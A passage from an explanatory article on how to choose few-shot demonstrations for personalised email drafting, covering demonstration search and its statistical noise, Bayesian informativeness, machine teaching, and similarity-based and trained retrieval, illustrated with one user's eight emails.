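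Ruth's first four emails are casual and her last four are formal, so each group would give a model a different idea of how she writes. Neither style is a general model's default.

URIAL's two sets also tied on average, over 1,000 instructions. Suppose set A scores 5 on half the requests and 4 on the rest, and set B does the reverse. Both average 4.5, but choosing the better set for each request would give an average of 5. Ruth has only one request, so she cares which set suits it.

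The harm to tuned models may not carry over to personal taste either. MT-Bench rewards answers that suit people in general, and a tuned model already writes those, so examples in another style can easily lower its score. For a personal email, the user wants the model to depart from its usual style. In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, participants preferred GPT-4's drafts when its prompt included their own emails.

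All of this suggests that alignment to personal taste is more sensitive to the choice of demonstrations, but it doesn't measure the difference. For a user who writes everything in one consistent style, any four samples might work. Measuring the difference would take an experiment that scores many sets of demonstrations for each of many people.

### Trying sets and keeping the best

When no property reliably identifies a good set of demonstrations, one can try several sets, score their outputs and keep the best. This takes a lot of computation. The first round of the search by Zhao and colleagues tested 100 prompts on 80 questions each, which meant generating at least 8,000 answers and having a model score them all.

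The scores are also noisy. If a set succeeds with probability p, the success rate measured over n trials has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If a set of demonstrations succeeds 70% of the time, its measured rate over ten trials could easily be 60% or 80%, because the standard error is 14.5 percentage points.

Picking the highest score makes the problem worse. Suppose all 70 of Ruth's sets are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of beating a fixed rival on any request. If she tries each set on ten requests, a given set has only a 5.5% chance of winning eight or more, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 70 will. After 700 comparisons, she would probably have a "best" set with a win rate of at least 80%, even though it is no better than the others.

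In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a simulated robot arm and consults recorded demonstrations as it works. Although it is not a language model writing text, its designers must also choose which examples to give it. For each task, such as putting a bottle on a rack, the researchers drew 60 random pools of five demonstrations from a collection of 20 and tested each pool in ten trials. The pools' success rates ranged from 30% to 100%. The researchers first took this to mean that the choice was decisive, but withdrew that conclusion after calculating how much the rates would vary by chance alone. Chance accounted for 73% to 100% of the observed variance, depending on the task.

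The trials were still useful when combined. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered the success rate of the pools that contained it, rather than relying on any one pool's score. Each demonstration was in about 15 pools, so its estimate drew on about 150 trials. The researchers then tested pools of the five highest-scoring demonstrations from new starting positions, on 19 tasks.

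| Pool of five | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring demonstrations | 66.4% |
| Most visually similar to the scene | 55.7% |
| Random | 55.5% |
| Lowest-scoring demonstrations | 43.8% |

The choice of demonstrations mattered by up to 23 points, but the estimates for single demonstrations were poor. When the researchers split the trials in half and scored the demonstrations on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14. The group of the five best demonstrations still differed from the group of the five worst because errors in the individual scores partly cancelled out.

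The full procedure took 600 trials and about 8.4 hours of processor time for each task. A shorter version tried ten random pools ten times each and kept the best. On the seven tasks where the researchers compared the two, the shorter version succeeded 73.8% of the time, the full one 77.5% and random pools 67.5%. The advantage of choosing by trial almost disappeared for pools of ten, because two pools of ten drawn from a collection of 20 tend to share many members.

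Ruth could use the same kind of regression. Each of her emails is in 35 of the 70 possible sets, so one draft from each set would give her 35 drafts with any given email and 35 without it. But a simple regression would miss how emails interact, such as when two work well separately but contradict each other. She would also have to judge 70 drafts. A model could judge them for her, but more trials would average out luck and not the model's biases.

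### Predicting which sets will work

Several methods from 2026 run the trials in advance on other requests and use the results to predict the outcome for a new one. To build one of them, DiSP, Wang and colleagues ran the main model on training questions with many random sets of demonstrations and recorded which answers were right. They then trained small models, called judges, to predict whether the main model would answer a given question correctly with a given set. For a new question, DiSP draws random sets until a judge accepts one, up to a limit.

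A short search can be enough. If a random set works with probability ρ, then K random sets include at least one that works with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)^K

If one demonstration set in five works, ten random draws will include at least one working set 89% of the time, though the judge still has to recognise it. On five classification tasks, DiSP raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy from 73.3% with a random set to 77.6%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 77.8% to 82.9%.

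Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Edit Once*, start from the examples most similar to the request and let a small model keep the set, delete one example or replace one with another candidate. During training, they rewarded the small model whenever the main model answered correctly with the resulting set. With a single example in the prompt, average accuracy over three classification tasks and four main models rose from 81.2% to 88.1%. The small model also helped with tasks and main models it had not seen in training. On maths problems, it made almost no difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

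With four examples in the prompt, making the best single change for each question would have raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one task by 26 points, while the trained editor raised it by 8.2. No editor could achieve the full 26 points, because finding the best change required knowing the correct answers. With the usual 16 candidates, each question also has 53 options (keep the set, delete one of the four examples, or replace one of the four with any of the other 12), and some of them produce the right answer by luck.

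Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, use a very simple predictor. They score each candidate by its word overlap with the request and its relative length, using a formula fitted to labelled data. They compared 12 methods on four datasets of user requests sorted by purpose, with five open models. Their scorer was consistently among the best, but no method was best in every test. Careful selection helped small models most and sometimes hurt large ones.

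All three methods rely on large collections of examples with known right answers. Ruth has eight emails, and only she can say whether a draft is right. A predictor trained on many other people's emails might work for her, as the editor did on new tasks, but these experiments did not test that.

### Testing Ruth's emails on one another

Ruth could still use her own emails as test cases, a method called leave-one-out. She hides one email, gives the model others as demonstrations, asks it to write the hidden one from its prompt, and compares the draft with the original. If she drops email 8, to her landlord, because it is so unlike her request, she has seven emails left.

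She might start by testing particular sets of four emails. Seven emails give 35 such sets, and each set leaves three emails to test it on. If each test is a win or a loss against some standard draft, a set can win zero to three times. With only four possible scores, at least nine of the 35 sets must have the same score. The tests are also uneven, because each set is tested on a different three emails. The set of emails 1 to 4, all casual, would be tested on the three formal emails and might do badly for that reason alone.

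It makes more sense to compare two rules for choosing a set. Rule A might be to use the four emails closest in topic to the hidden one, and rule B to use two casual emails and two formal ones. Ruth hides each of the seven emails in turn, applies both rules to the other six, and picks the better of the two drafts. The table shows how little she can learn from these seven comparisons, assuming they are independent.

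| How often rule A really gives the better draft | Chance that A wins all seven | Chance that B wins most of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 50% |
| 60% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 70% | 8.2% | 13% |
| 80% | 21% | 3% |

Only a rule that won all seven comparisons would be convincingly better. Even if the rules were equally good, there would be a 12.5% chance that one of them won at least six. But if rule A were better for 70% of emails, a large advantage, it would still win all seven only about one time in 12, and rule B would come out ahead about one time in eight. Ruth would need about 50 comparisons to detect an advantage of that size reliably.

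A finer score than win or lose would help a little. With access to a model's probabilities, Ruth could skip the drafts and measure how probable each hidden email becomes under each rule. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) used this kind of score to choose the wording of a prompt with only five examples. The paper tested nine models, including GPT-3, the largest, on recalling facts such as a person's place of birth, and averaged the results over all 120 orders of the examples. For most of the models, the wording chosen by leave-one-out beat the average wording only about 56% of the time. About 27% of the time, it lowered accuracy by around 13%. The models are old and the choice was between wordings, not examples, but Ruth would still have as few emails to test on with a newer model.

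Seven drafts can still reveal an obvious failure. If one rule makes the model write in capitals or copy whole sentences from old emails, Ruth will notice within the first few drafts.

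## Informativeness: what a set of demonstrations tells the learner

Ruth has too few emails to choose a set by trial, but she could look for informative emails, which narrow down what she might want. The evidence on informativeness comes mainly from theory, artificial data and simple games, although one experiment from October 2026 had language models infer the preferences of simulated users.

### Three hypotheses about Ruth

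Suppose a learner has seen none of Ruth's emails and considers three hypotheses: she always writes informally, she does so only to friends, or she does so only about films. Each starts with a probability of one third. People sometimes break their habits, so each hypothesis gives an informal email a probability of 0.9 where it predicts one and 0.1 where it doesn't. After each email, the learner applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave that email, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1.

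Email 2 is a slangy message to an old friend about a film. All three hypotheses predict an informal email, so the rule multiplies each one's probability by 0.9, and after the division each is still one third. Ten more emails to friends about films would leave these probabilities unchanged. Email 4, a casual message to her supervisor about a thesis chapter, has a much larger effect.

| Ruth writes informally | Before | Probability of email 4 | Product | After |
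|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 9/11 |
| Only to friends | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 1/11 |
| Only about films | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 1/11 |

The effect depends on the ratio between the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the same email. For email 2, every ratio is 1. For email 4, the ratio between "always" and either rival is 9. The ratio between the two rivals is still 1, so email 4 can't help a learner decide between friends and films.

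The value of an email therefore depends on the rest of the set. Email 5, the formal one to her supervisor, cuts "always" to 1/19 and leaves the other two tied at 9/19 each. Adding email 1, the joking one about pizza, breaks the tie, and "only to friends" rises to 9/11 if lab mates count as friends.

How much a set of demonstrations tells the learner also depends on which hypotheses the learner has. Emails 4 and 5 together return all three hypotheses to exactly one third, because each predicts one of the two emails and not the other. A fourth hypothesis could be that Ruth turns formal when she asks for something the reader could refuse, such as moving a meeting. This hypothesis predicts both emails, so if all four start at 25%, the same two emails raise it to 75%.

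### Do language models learn this way?

This calculation describes an ideal learner. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that language models approximate it when they learn from examples in a prompt. A training document usually keeps to one underlying concept, such as the biography of a person, and a model can predict the later words better by inferring the concept from the earlier ones. It can then do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In symbols,

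P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. Examples work by raising the probability of the right concept. After n examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to the right one has changed by a factor of exp(n × r), where r is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give an example. If r is negative, the rival fades exponentially. An email that favours the right hypothesis by 9 to 1 has r = −2.2, so two such emails cut the rival's relative weight to 1/81. If r is 0, the rival keeps its full weight however many examples the prompt contains.

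Xie and colleagues proved that a language model infers the right concept from a prompt if the examples distinguish it well enough from every other concept. Moving from one example to the next introduces error because ordinary text doesn't make such jumps. A real biography, for instance, wouldn't jump from Einstein to Gandhi. The evidence from each example has to outweigh the error from the jumps, which is easier when the examples are longer.

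They tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 64, and with the length of each example. But extra examples didn't help networks whose training documents all came from a single concept, and networks trained on all five failed when the prompt used a new concept. On this account, examples select a style that the model has already learned in training. A large model has learned many styles, but it may not have learned one that matches Ruth's exact habits.

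Later work applies the idea more widely. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes several successors, including one that treats the model as inferring a topic. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to large models.

There is also direct evidence against the view that in-context learning is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner's predictions shouldn't change, on average, after it generates extra data from those predictions, because the generated data contain no new information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model 50 flips of a biased coin and had it continue the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed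 within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further flips, they often drifted outside it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

Order is another problem. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of Ruth's emails shouldn't matter to an ideal learner. But in the artificial tests by Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

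Newer models come much closer to an ideal learner when they can reason at length before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. With reasoning switched off, they tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. On both tasks, the probability that each model gave the right answer ended up more than 30 points below the ideal learner's. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal learner on the simpler protein problems, and its judgments about animals stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. For problems with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it couldn't run, but it did well once it could run code.

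The protein prompts listed every hypothesis and all the relevant probabilities. Ruth's emails don't come with a list of possible preferences, so the model has to supply its own, as it did with the animals.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to few-shot alignment. A simulated user has hidden preferences about a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024, agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is chance. It agreed 69% of the time after fine-tuning on the correct choices, and 84% of the time after fine-tuning on the ideal assistant's recommendations, which include its reasonable mistakes. So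 a small model may learn almost nothing from a few informative choices unless it has been trained to use them.

Ruth can rely on the Bayesian account more for identifying emails that can't help than for predicting how much the others will help. An email that two hypotheses predict equally well gives any learner no grounds for choosing between them. If the hypotheses predict different emails, an ideal learner would notice the difference, but a particular model might not.

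### Ruling out preferences

Machine teaching is the study of choosing the smallest set of examples that teaches a learner something the teacher already knows. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to learners that watch someone act and infer the rewards behind the actions. They describe a preference as a list of weights, one for each feature of a situation, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features. A demonstration implies that the chosen action was at least as good as each alternative:

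w · (μ_chosen − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

Here w is the vector of weights, and each μ is the expected sum of the features the demonstrator encounters after taking that action, with later steps counting less. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side.

Their example has only two weights, so it fits on a flat sheet of paper. A grid has two rows of three cells, with the exit at the top left. The top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A demonstrator starting at the top right could reach the exit through the grey cell, but goes the long way round, along the bottom row. If a white cell is worth w and a grey one g, then

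w + 0.9w + 0.81w + 0.729w + 0.656w ≥ w + 0.9g + 0.81w

which simplifies to g ≤ 2.539w. The demonstrator also heads for the exit instead of staying to collect more reward, so w can't be positive. If a white cell costs 1, a grey cell must cost at least 2.539.

Suppose the demonstrator starts at the bottom middle. Both routes to the exit have the same length, so avoiding the grey cell shows only that it costs at least as much as a white one. A learner could conclude that the grey cell costs 2. From the top right, the shortcut would then have a total cost of 3.61 and the long way 4.10, so the learner would take the shortcut, whereas the demonstrator would take the long way.

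If w is plotted on one axis and g on the other, each possible preference is a direction from the origin, because doubling both weights leaves the behaviour unchanged. Before any demonstration, all 360 degrees are possible. The demonstration from the bottom middle leaves a wedge of 45 degrees, and the one from the top right leaves 21.5 degrees within that wedge. Both demonstrators follow the same preference without error, but the one at the top right faces a harder choice.

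To find a small set of demonstrations, Brown and Niekum list the inequalities that together determine the correct behaviour and remove any that follow from the others. They then look for the fewest demonstrations that together imply all the remaining inequalities. This is the set-cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so their method, SCOT, uses a greedy search. At each step it adds the demonstration that implies the most inequalities not yet covered.

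An experiment compared SCOT with an older method that picks whichever demonstration most reduces the estimated volume of the remaining space of possible weights. On 20 random grids with eight features, the older method chose 8.5 demonstrations on average, and its learner acted wrongly in 18.6% of cells. SCOT chose 17.2 on average, and its learner acted wrongly in 0.7%. The older method stopped too early because its volume estimate could fall to zero before the demonstrations had narrowed down the weights enough.

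The same procedure works on Ruth's emails if she knows her own rule. Suppose that she writes formally when she asks for something the reader could refuse, and that she has met her landlord but not the conference organiser. The table lists four wrong rules and the emails that contradict each one.

| Wrong rule | Emails that contradict it |
|---|---|
| Always informal | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Always formal | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
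| Formal only to people she has never met | 5, 8 |
| Informal only to friends and lab mates | 4 |

Emails 4 and 5 together contradict all four wrong rules, while the larger set of emails 1, 2, 6 and 7 contradicts only the two "always" rules.

Ruth may not need to rule out every wrong rule. She is asking her supervisor for a reference, which he could refuse, so the draft should be formal. Two of the wrong rules would make it formal anyway, and email 5 alone contradicts the other two. Brown and Niekum rely on the same point, since their learner doesn't have to find the demonstrator's exact weights, only weights that lead to the same behaviour.

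### Showing and doing

People who mean to teach choose different demonstrations from people who are simply getting something done. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, which first appeared in 2016, model the difference in three steps. Someone doing a task usually takes the actions with the highest reward. An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward R from the actions. Someone showing the task anticipates this and picks a demonstration d according to how well it would lead the observer to the right answer:

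P_showing(d | R) ∝ P_observing(R | d)^α

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best demonstration. The paper uses the example of teaching someone what "even number" means. The demonstrations 2, 2 and 2 are all correct, but 2, 18 and 202 are much better, because a learner who saw only twos might think the term meant "the number 2".

Suppose Ruth writes informally to everyone and has to choose between email 2 and email 4. In her ordinary work, she would be equally likely to write either informally. The observer's probability for the right hypothesis is 1/3 after email 2 and 9/11 after email 4. A teacher would choose email 4 about 71% of the time with α at 1, and about 86% of the time with α at 2.

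Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 people each. In one, people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The other half, the teachers, earned one if a partner watching their moves could work out where the reward was. For two of the goals, the model predicted that teachers would prefer a route that ruled out the other goals early. Teachers took that route 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for the other group. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

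In the other experiment, coloured tiles could be safe or cost points, and plain white tiles were always safe. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Teachers visited a wider variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available. They also went back over tiles they had already crossed, 1.38 times per round on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. These detours didn't help them reach the end, but showed an observer which colours were safe.

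The researchers then gave both groups' routes to a standard learning algorithm that assumed everyone was doing the task rather than teaching. The algorithm still recovered the tiles' true values better from the teachers' routes, so a learner can benefit from good teaching without recognising it.

Ruth wrote all eight of her emails to get something done. She can choose demonstrations from them, but the most useful example may not be among them. She could write a new one for teaching, such as a casual note to the landlord that asks for nothing. This would show that her email about the heater was formal because she was making a request, not because she was writing to the landlord.

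### What the teacher has to know

The argument for choosing informative demonstrations assumes that the teacher knows the preference. SCOT starts from the true reward, and Ho and colleagues told their teachers which tiles were safe. Ruth may recognise an email as hers without knowing the rule behind it. If she could state the rule, she could put it in the prompt. Even without knowing the full rule, she can ask what a stranger might wrongly conclude from the emails she has picked, and look for another email that would correct the mistake.

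Brown and Niekum's guarantees also assume error-free demonstrations. If Ruth wrote email 4 in a hurry and regretted the tone, strict inequalities would permanently rule out her true preference. The hypotheses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would not rule it out, but one misleading email would still shift the odds against it by a factor of 9. DITTO runs a similar risk because it assumes that the user's text is better than the model's. The most informative emails are also the riskiest, because a mistaken email does more damage the more hypotheses it contradicts.

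The teacher must also know how the learner reasons. Emails 4 and 5 are the best pair for a learner that considers whether the reader could refuse, but worthless to one that considers only friends and films. Ruth can't inspect a model's hypotheses, but she could ask it to state the rule it has inferred from her emails. The stated rule may differ from what guides its writing. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a similar idea in robotics, where the robot corrects a teacher's false beliefs about what it knows. In a study with people, statements that allowed for the teacher's possible biases led to more informative teaching.

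A learner may also do better if it treats the demonstrations as chosen by a teacher. Brown and Niekum built a learner that searches for preferences under which the demonstrations would be both correct and well chosen. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned more efficiently from SCOT's demonstrations than a standard learner did. Ruth could similarly add a line to the prompt saying that she picked these emails to show when her tone changes. This is easy to try, but the ball-sorting result is weak evidence that a language model would use the hint well.

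### Departure from the model's default

*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes a teacher that can observe the learner's behaviour but not its internal state. The teacher tests the learner from time to time, compares the learner's behaviour with its own, and demonstrates the task where the difference in expected reward is largest.

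This teaching method was tested in a driving simulator with eight kinds of road. The learner could already avoid other cars and stones, but still had to learn to keep off grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of a restricted lane. The teacher mostly picked roads that required the new skills, and the learner improved much faster than with random demonstrations. On the road with the restricted lane, the learner even did better than with a teacher that knew exactly how it updated its weights.

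The equivalent for a language model would be to choose demonstrations that differ most from what the model writes by default. Bayes' rule suggests why this might work. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 80% that Ruth wants its usual polite style for supervisors and 20% that she wants something more casual. A formal email to an unknown professor is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change these probabilities. Email 4 is nine times as likely if she wants the casual style, so it raises the probability of that hypothesis from 20% to 69%. Email users' heavy edits to GPT-4's drafts suggest that such differences are common. But the case for choosing demonstrations this way is inferred from theory and a driving simulator, and the method still needs to be tested on language models.

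It could fail in at least two ways. First, a departure may be an accident. Kamalaruban and colleagues measured the gap by the teacher's own reward, which excluded differences the teacher didn't care about. An embedding or a count of changed words would include them, so Ruth's second apology in email 5 would count even if it was accidental.

The other is that the learner may be unable to learn what the demonstration shows. In a second driving experiment, the teacher liked the restricted lane except when police were present. One learner just added up its feature weights, so it couldn't represent this exception. The gap on that road never closed, so the teacher kept demonstrating the same road, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared with a learner that could represent the exception. A language model might similarly fail to pick up a private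 joke from any number of examples, and each example would take the place of an email it could learn from.

Ruth can check where her emails depart from the model's default by having it write all eight from their one-line prompts, with no demonstrations, and comparing the drafts with her originals. She should count only the differences she wants the model to learn. Her joking emails would probably differ most, but she doesn't want jokes in a request for a reference. Email 6 might match the model's default tone and still be useful for its direct opening.

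## Similarity to the request

An informative email teaches a model about Ruth in general, but she has one particular email to write. A common rule is to choose the demonstrations closest to that new email. The first large test of this rule used GPT-3 on tasks with right answers. Later tests used real people's reviews, headlines and tweets, and mostly scored a draft by how many words it shared with what the person wrote.

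### Close to the request or close to one another

For a request q and demonstrations d₁ to d_k, the similarity of the set to the request is the average of the individual similarities:

[cos(q, d₁) + … + cos(q, d_k)] / k

Cohesiveness is the average similarity over all pairs of demonstrations, so it doesn't measure how similar they are to the request. Suppose embeddings are arrows on a flat page and the request points north. Two demonstrations that point 30 degrees to either side of north are both close to the request, with a similarity of 0.87, but vary more from each other, with a similarity of 0.50. Two that point 80 and 85 degrees east of north are far from the request, with similarities of 0.17 and 0.09, but have a similarity of 0.996 to each other.

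Demonstrations that are very similar to the request must also be similar to each other. If two demonstrations each have a positive similarity s to the request, their similarity to each other is at least 2s² − 1. This minimum is 0.81 when s is 0.95, but about zero when s is 0.70, so at 0.70 the demonstrations could be unrelated.

Emails 4 and 6 are both close to Ruth's request, one in recipient and the other in topic, but they have little in common with each other. Emails 1 and 2 are alike in their jokes and unlike the request in every way.

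### Nearest-neighbour selection

The standard algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of the prompt in each demonstration. This needs doing only once.
2. Compute an embedding of the request with the same model.
3. Calculate the similarity between the request and each prompt.
4. Put the k most similar demonstrations, prompts and outputs together, ahead of the request.

Ruth would need eight similarity calculations, whereas comparing sets of demonstrations would mean considering 70 sets. Scoring each demonstration separately saves this work, but the algorithm then can't detect when two of its choices are near-duplicates.

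Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, compared this algorithm with choosing examples at random. In a preliminary check on 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten closest examples in its prompt and 31% with the ten farthest. The table shows the main results. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the output overlaps with human-written text in short runs of words. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. The general encoder is an embedding model with no extra training, and the last column gives the best score among all the encoders tried.

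| Task | Examples in the prompt | Random | Nearest, general encoder | Nearest, best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 3 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| Describing data from a table (BLEU) | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

Most of the gains are large, but on TriviaQA the general encoder did worse than choosing demonstrations at random. The measure of similarity has to suit the task. Encoders trained to compare the meanings of sentences did better than the general encoder on all three sets of questions but slightly worse on film reviews, where an encoder trained to recognise praise and criticism did best.

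The size of the pool matters too. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of available Natural Questions examples from 1,000 to 70,000, accuracy hardly changed under random selection but rose under nearest-neighbour selection, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a very close example. Ruth's pool has eight emails, and 53 of the 70 possible sets of four include at least two of the nearest four, so the algorithm has little room to improve on random selection.

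Later results on other models are less favourable. Wen and colleagues improved classification accuracy by editing prompts that began with the most similar example, so that example was often not the best available. For the simulated robot arm, the most similar demonstrations did no better than random ones.

### Why close examples help

A close example can supply content. One GPT-3 task was to describe a basketball player's college record from a table. With random examples, the model invented a "senior year at the University of Texas". With two close examples, both about other players' averages, it correctly gave the player's points, rebounds and assists.

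For factual questions, the content may include the answer. Liu and colleagues also tried copying the answer from the nearest example instead of using GPT-3, and this was right for 24% of the Natural Questions, so some of the gain on that task probably came from finding the answer in the prompt. A personal email has no such answer to find, and content from an old email can end up where it doesn't belong. Email 6 contains the details of a placement Ruth has already asked about, and a model might copy them into her request for a reference.

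Close examples also show what kind of output the request calls for. With random examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered "Where did the Dewey decimal system come from?" as if it asked for a place, giving the Library of Congress. The nearest examples were other questions about where things came from, such as the formula for the area of a circle, and with those GPT-3 named Melvil Dewey. This reason applies fairly well to email too, since a past request for a placement shows roughly how long such a message should be and what it needs to include.

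The third reason, that similar cases tend to call for the same decision, is the weakest for personal preferences. It can fail even on tasks with right answers. Liu and colleagues labelled each film review by a vote of its nearest neighbours under the general encoder, and got 50.2% right, no better than guessing. Apparently, reviews close in meaning were as likely to have opposite verdicts as the same one. GPT-3 still did better with those neighbours than with random examples, but it could already recognise a bad review, whereas it would need the examples to learn how Ruth writes to her supervisor.

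Suppose Ruth gets the placement and wants to tell her lab mates. The closest email in topic is email 6, a formal message to a professor she had never met, but the tone she wants is in emails 1 and 3, which are about pizza and a freezer. Email 6 has a suitable tone for her actual request, but only because asking a stranger for a placement and asking a supervisor for a reference both call for some formality. Emails 4 and 5, the closest in recipient, have opposite tones. Ruth could instead compare the emails by the features that determine her tone, such as who will read the message and whether it asks for a favour, but she would need to know what those features are.

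### Retrieval from a user's own documents

Retrieval-augmented generation means searching a collection for relevant texts and adding them to the prompt. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the dominant approach for personalised writing assistants, with the user's past writing as the collection. Much of the research uses LaMP, a benchmark of short tasks such as writing a headline in a particular journalist's style.

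Many of these systems don't use embeddings at all. They use BM25, a formula that scores each document by the words it shares with the request. Rare words count for more. In a common version, a word that appears in n of N documents has the weight

ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

and the formula then adjusts for how often the word appears and how long the document is. If the prompts for Ruth's emails use the words in the table of her emails, "summer" and "placement" each appear in one prompt of eight and have a weight of 1.79. "Supervisor" appears in two and has a weight of 1.28. Before adjustments, email 6 scores about 3.6 and emails 4 and 5 score 1.3 each. The other five share no important word with the request, so the choice of a fourth demonstration is close to arbitrary.

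*CARD* (2026) uses BM25 to retrieve four past texts for each request, on the grounds that embeddings are slower and at best slightly more accurate. *MIRROR* (2026) retrieves two and searches the user's outputs as well as the prompts, so a request could match a word in the body of an old email.

Tests of whether similarity beats simpler rules have had mixed results. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025), one of the less encouraging, had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write product reviews for particular users and compared several ways of choosing from each user's earlier reviews. The scores below measure the overlap in single words with the user's real review, from 0 to 1.

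| Reviews of | Random choice | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.3287 | 0.3325 |
| Films and television | 0.2955 | 0.2953 |
| CDs and vinyl | 0.3064 | 0.3066 |

Embeddings did about as well as BM25, and the user's most recent reviews did best. Random choice is a stronger baseline here than in the GPT-3 tests because the user wrote every candidate. Any handful of the user's reviews shows how they write, and choosing the reviews closest to the new product adds almost nothing by this measure.

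*MemWeaver* (2025) found the opposite order, with embeddings consistently ahead of both BM25 and recency, though recency again beat random choice. The best rule evidently depends on the data. Recency is easy to try, and it may work better for a user whose habits have changed. If Ruth wrote email 5 in her first month and email 4 last week, the difference in tone may just mean she now knows her supervisor better.

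### Training a retriever on what helps

If topic is a poor guide to usefulness, one can measure usefulness directly. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) does this with leave-one-out, which hides each text in turn and has the model draft it with one candidate at a time as the only demonstration. The candidate's score is the draft's ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that the draft and the hidden text share in the same order. With Ruth's eight emails, trying each as a demonstration for each of the others would take 8 × 7 = 56 drafts. The scores would show which emails help with her old prompts, but not which help with the new one. The method partly addresses this by comparing texts only within clusters.

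A trained retriever goes further by learning to predict usefulness for requests it hasn't seen. PEARL, a writing assistant by Mysore, Lu and colleagues that first appeared in 2023, is the best-known example for personal writing. Its training data consist of requests, the texts that users really wrote in response, and their earlier documents. For each document, the usefulness score is roughly

log P(real text | request, document) − log P(real text | request)

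A positive score means the document made the model more likely to write what the user wrote. An old text on the same topic scores badly if it makes the model more likely to use the wrong tone.

The retriever then learns to reproduce these scores from the request and the document alone. In a simplified version, suppose three documents score 2, 1 and 0. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives target shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Training reduces the gap between these targets and the retriever's shares, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σ t log(t / s), where t is a document's target share and s is the retriever's.

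Shares alone don't show whether any document helps. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same 67%, 24% and 9%, although all three documents do harm. PEARL therefore trains the retriever to keep its scores in proportion to the actual benefit. If even the top score is low, nothing in the pool is likely to help, and the system can revise the draft instead of relying on it. PEARL also trains only on requests that seem likely to benefit from personalisation, because a request that everyone would answer the same way provides little evidence of which documents are useful.

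In *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024) trained retrievers in two ways. One used reinforcement learning, with the quality of the final text as the reward, and the other used the language model's judgments of the documents as training targets. They also trained a model to pick a retriever for each request, which suggests that no single retriever is always best. The methods brought statistically significant improvements on six of seven LaMP datasets.

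All of this requires training data from many users. Ruth could use a retriever trained on other people's writing, but it would have learned what usually helps people, and her habits may be unusual. *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also retrieves documents from users similar to the current one. That could fill gaps in a small pool, but the output might sound like someone else instead of Ruth.

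### Author features and other people's writing

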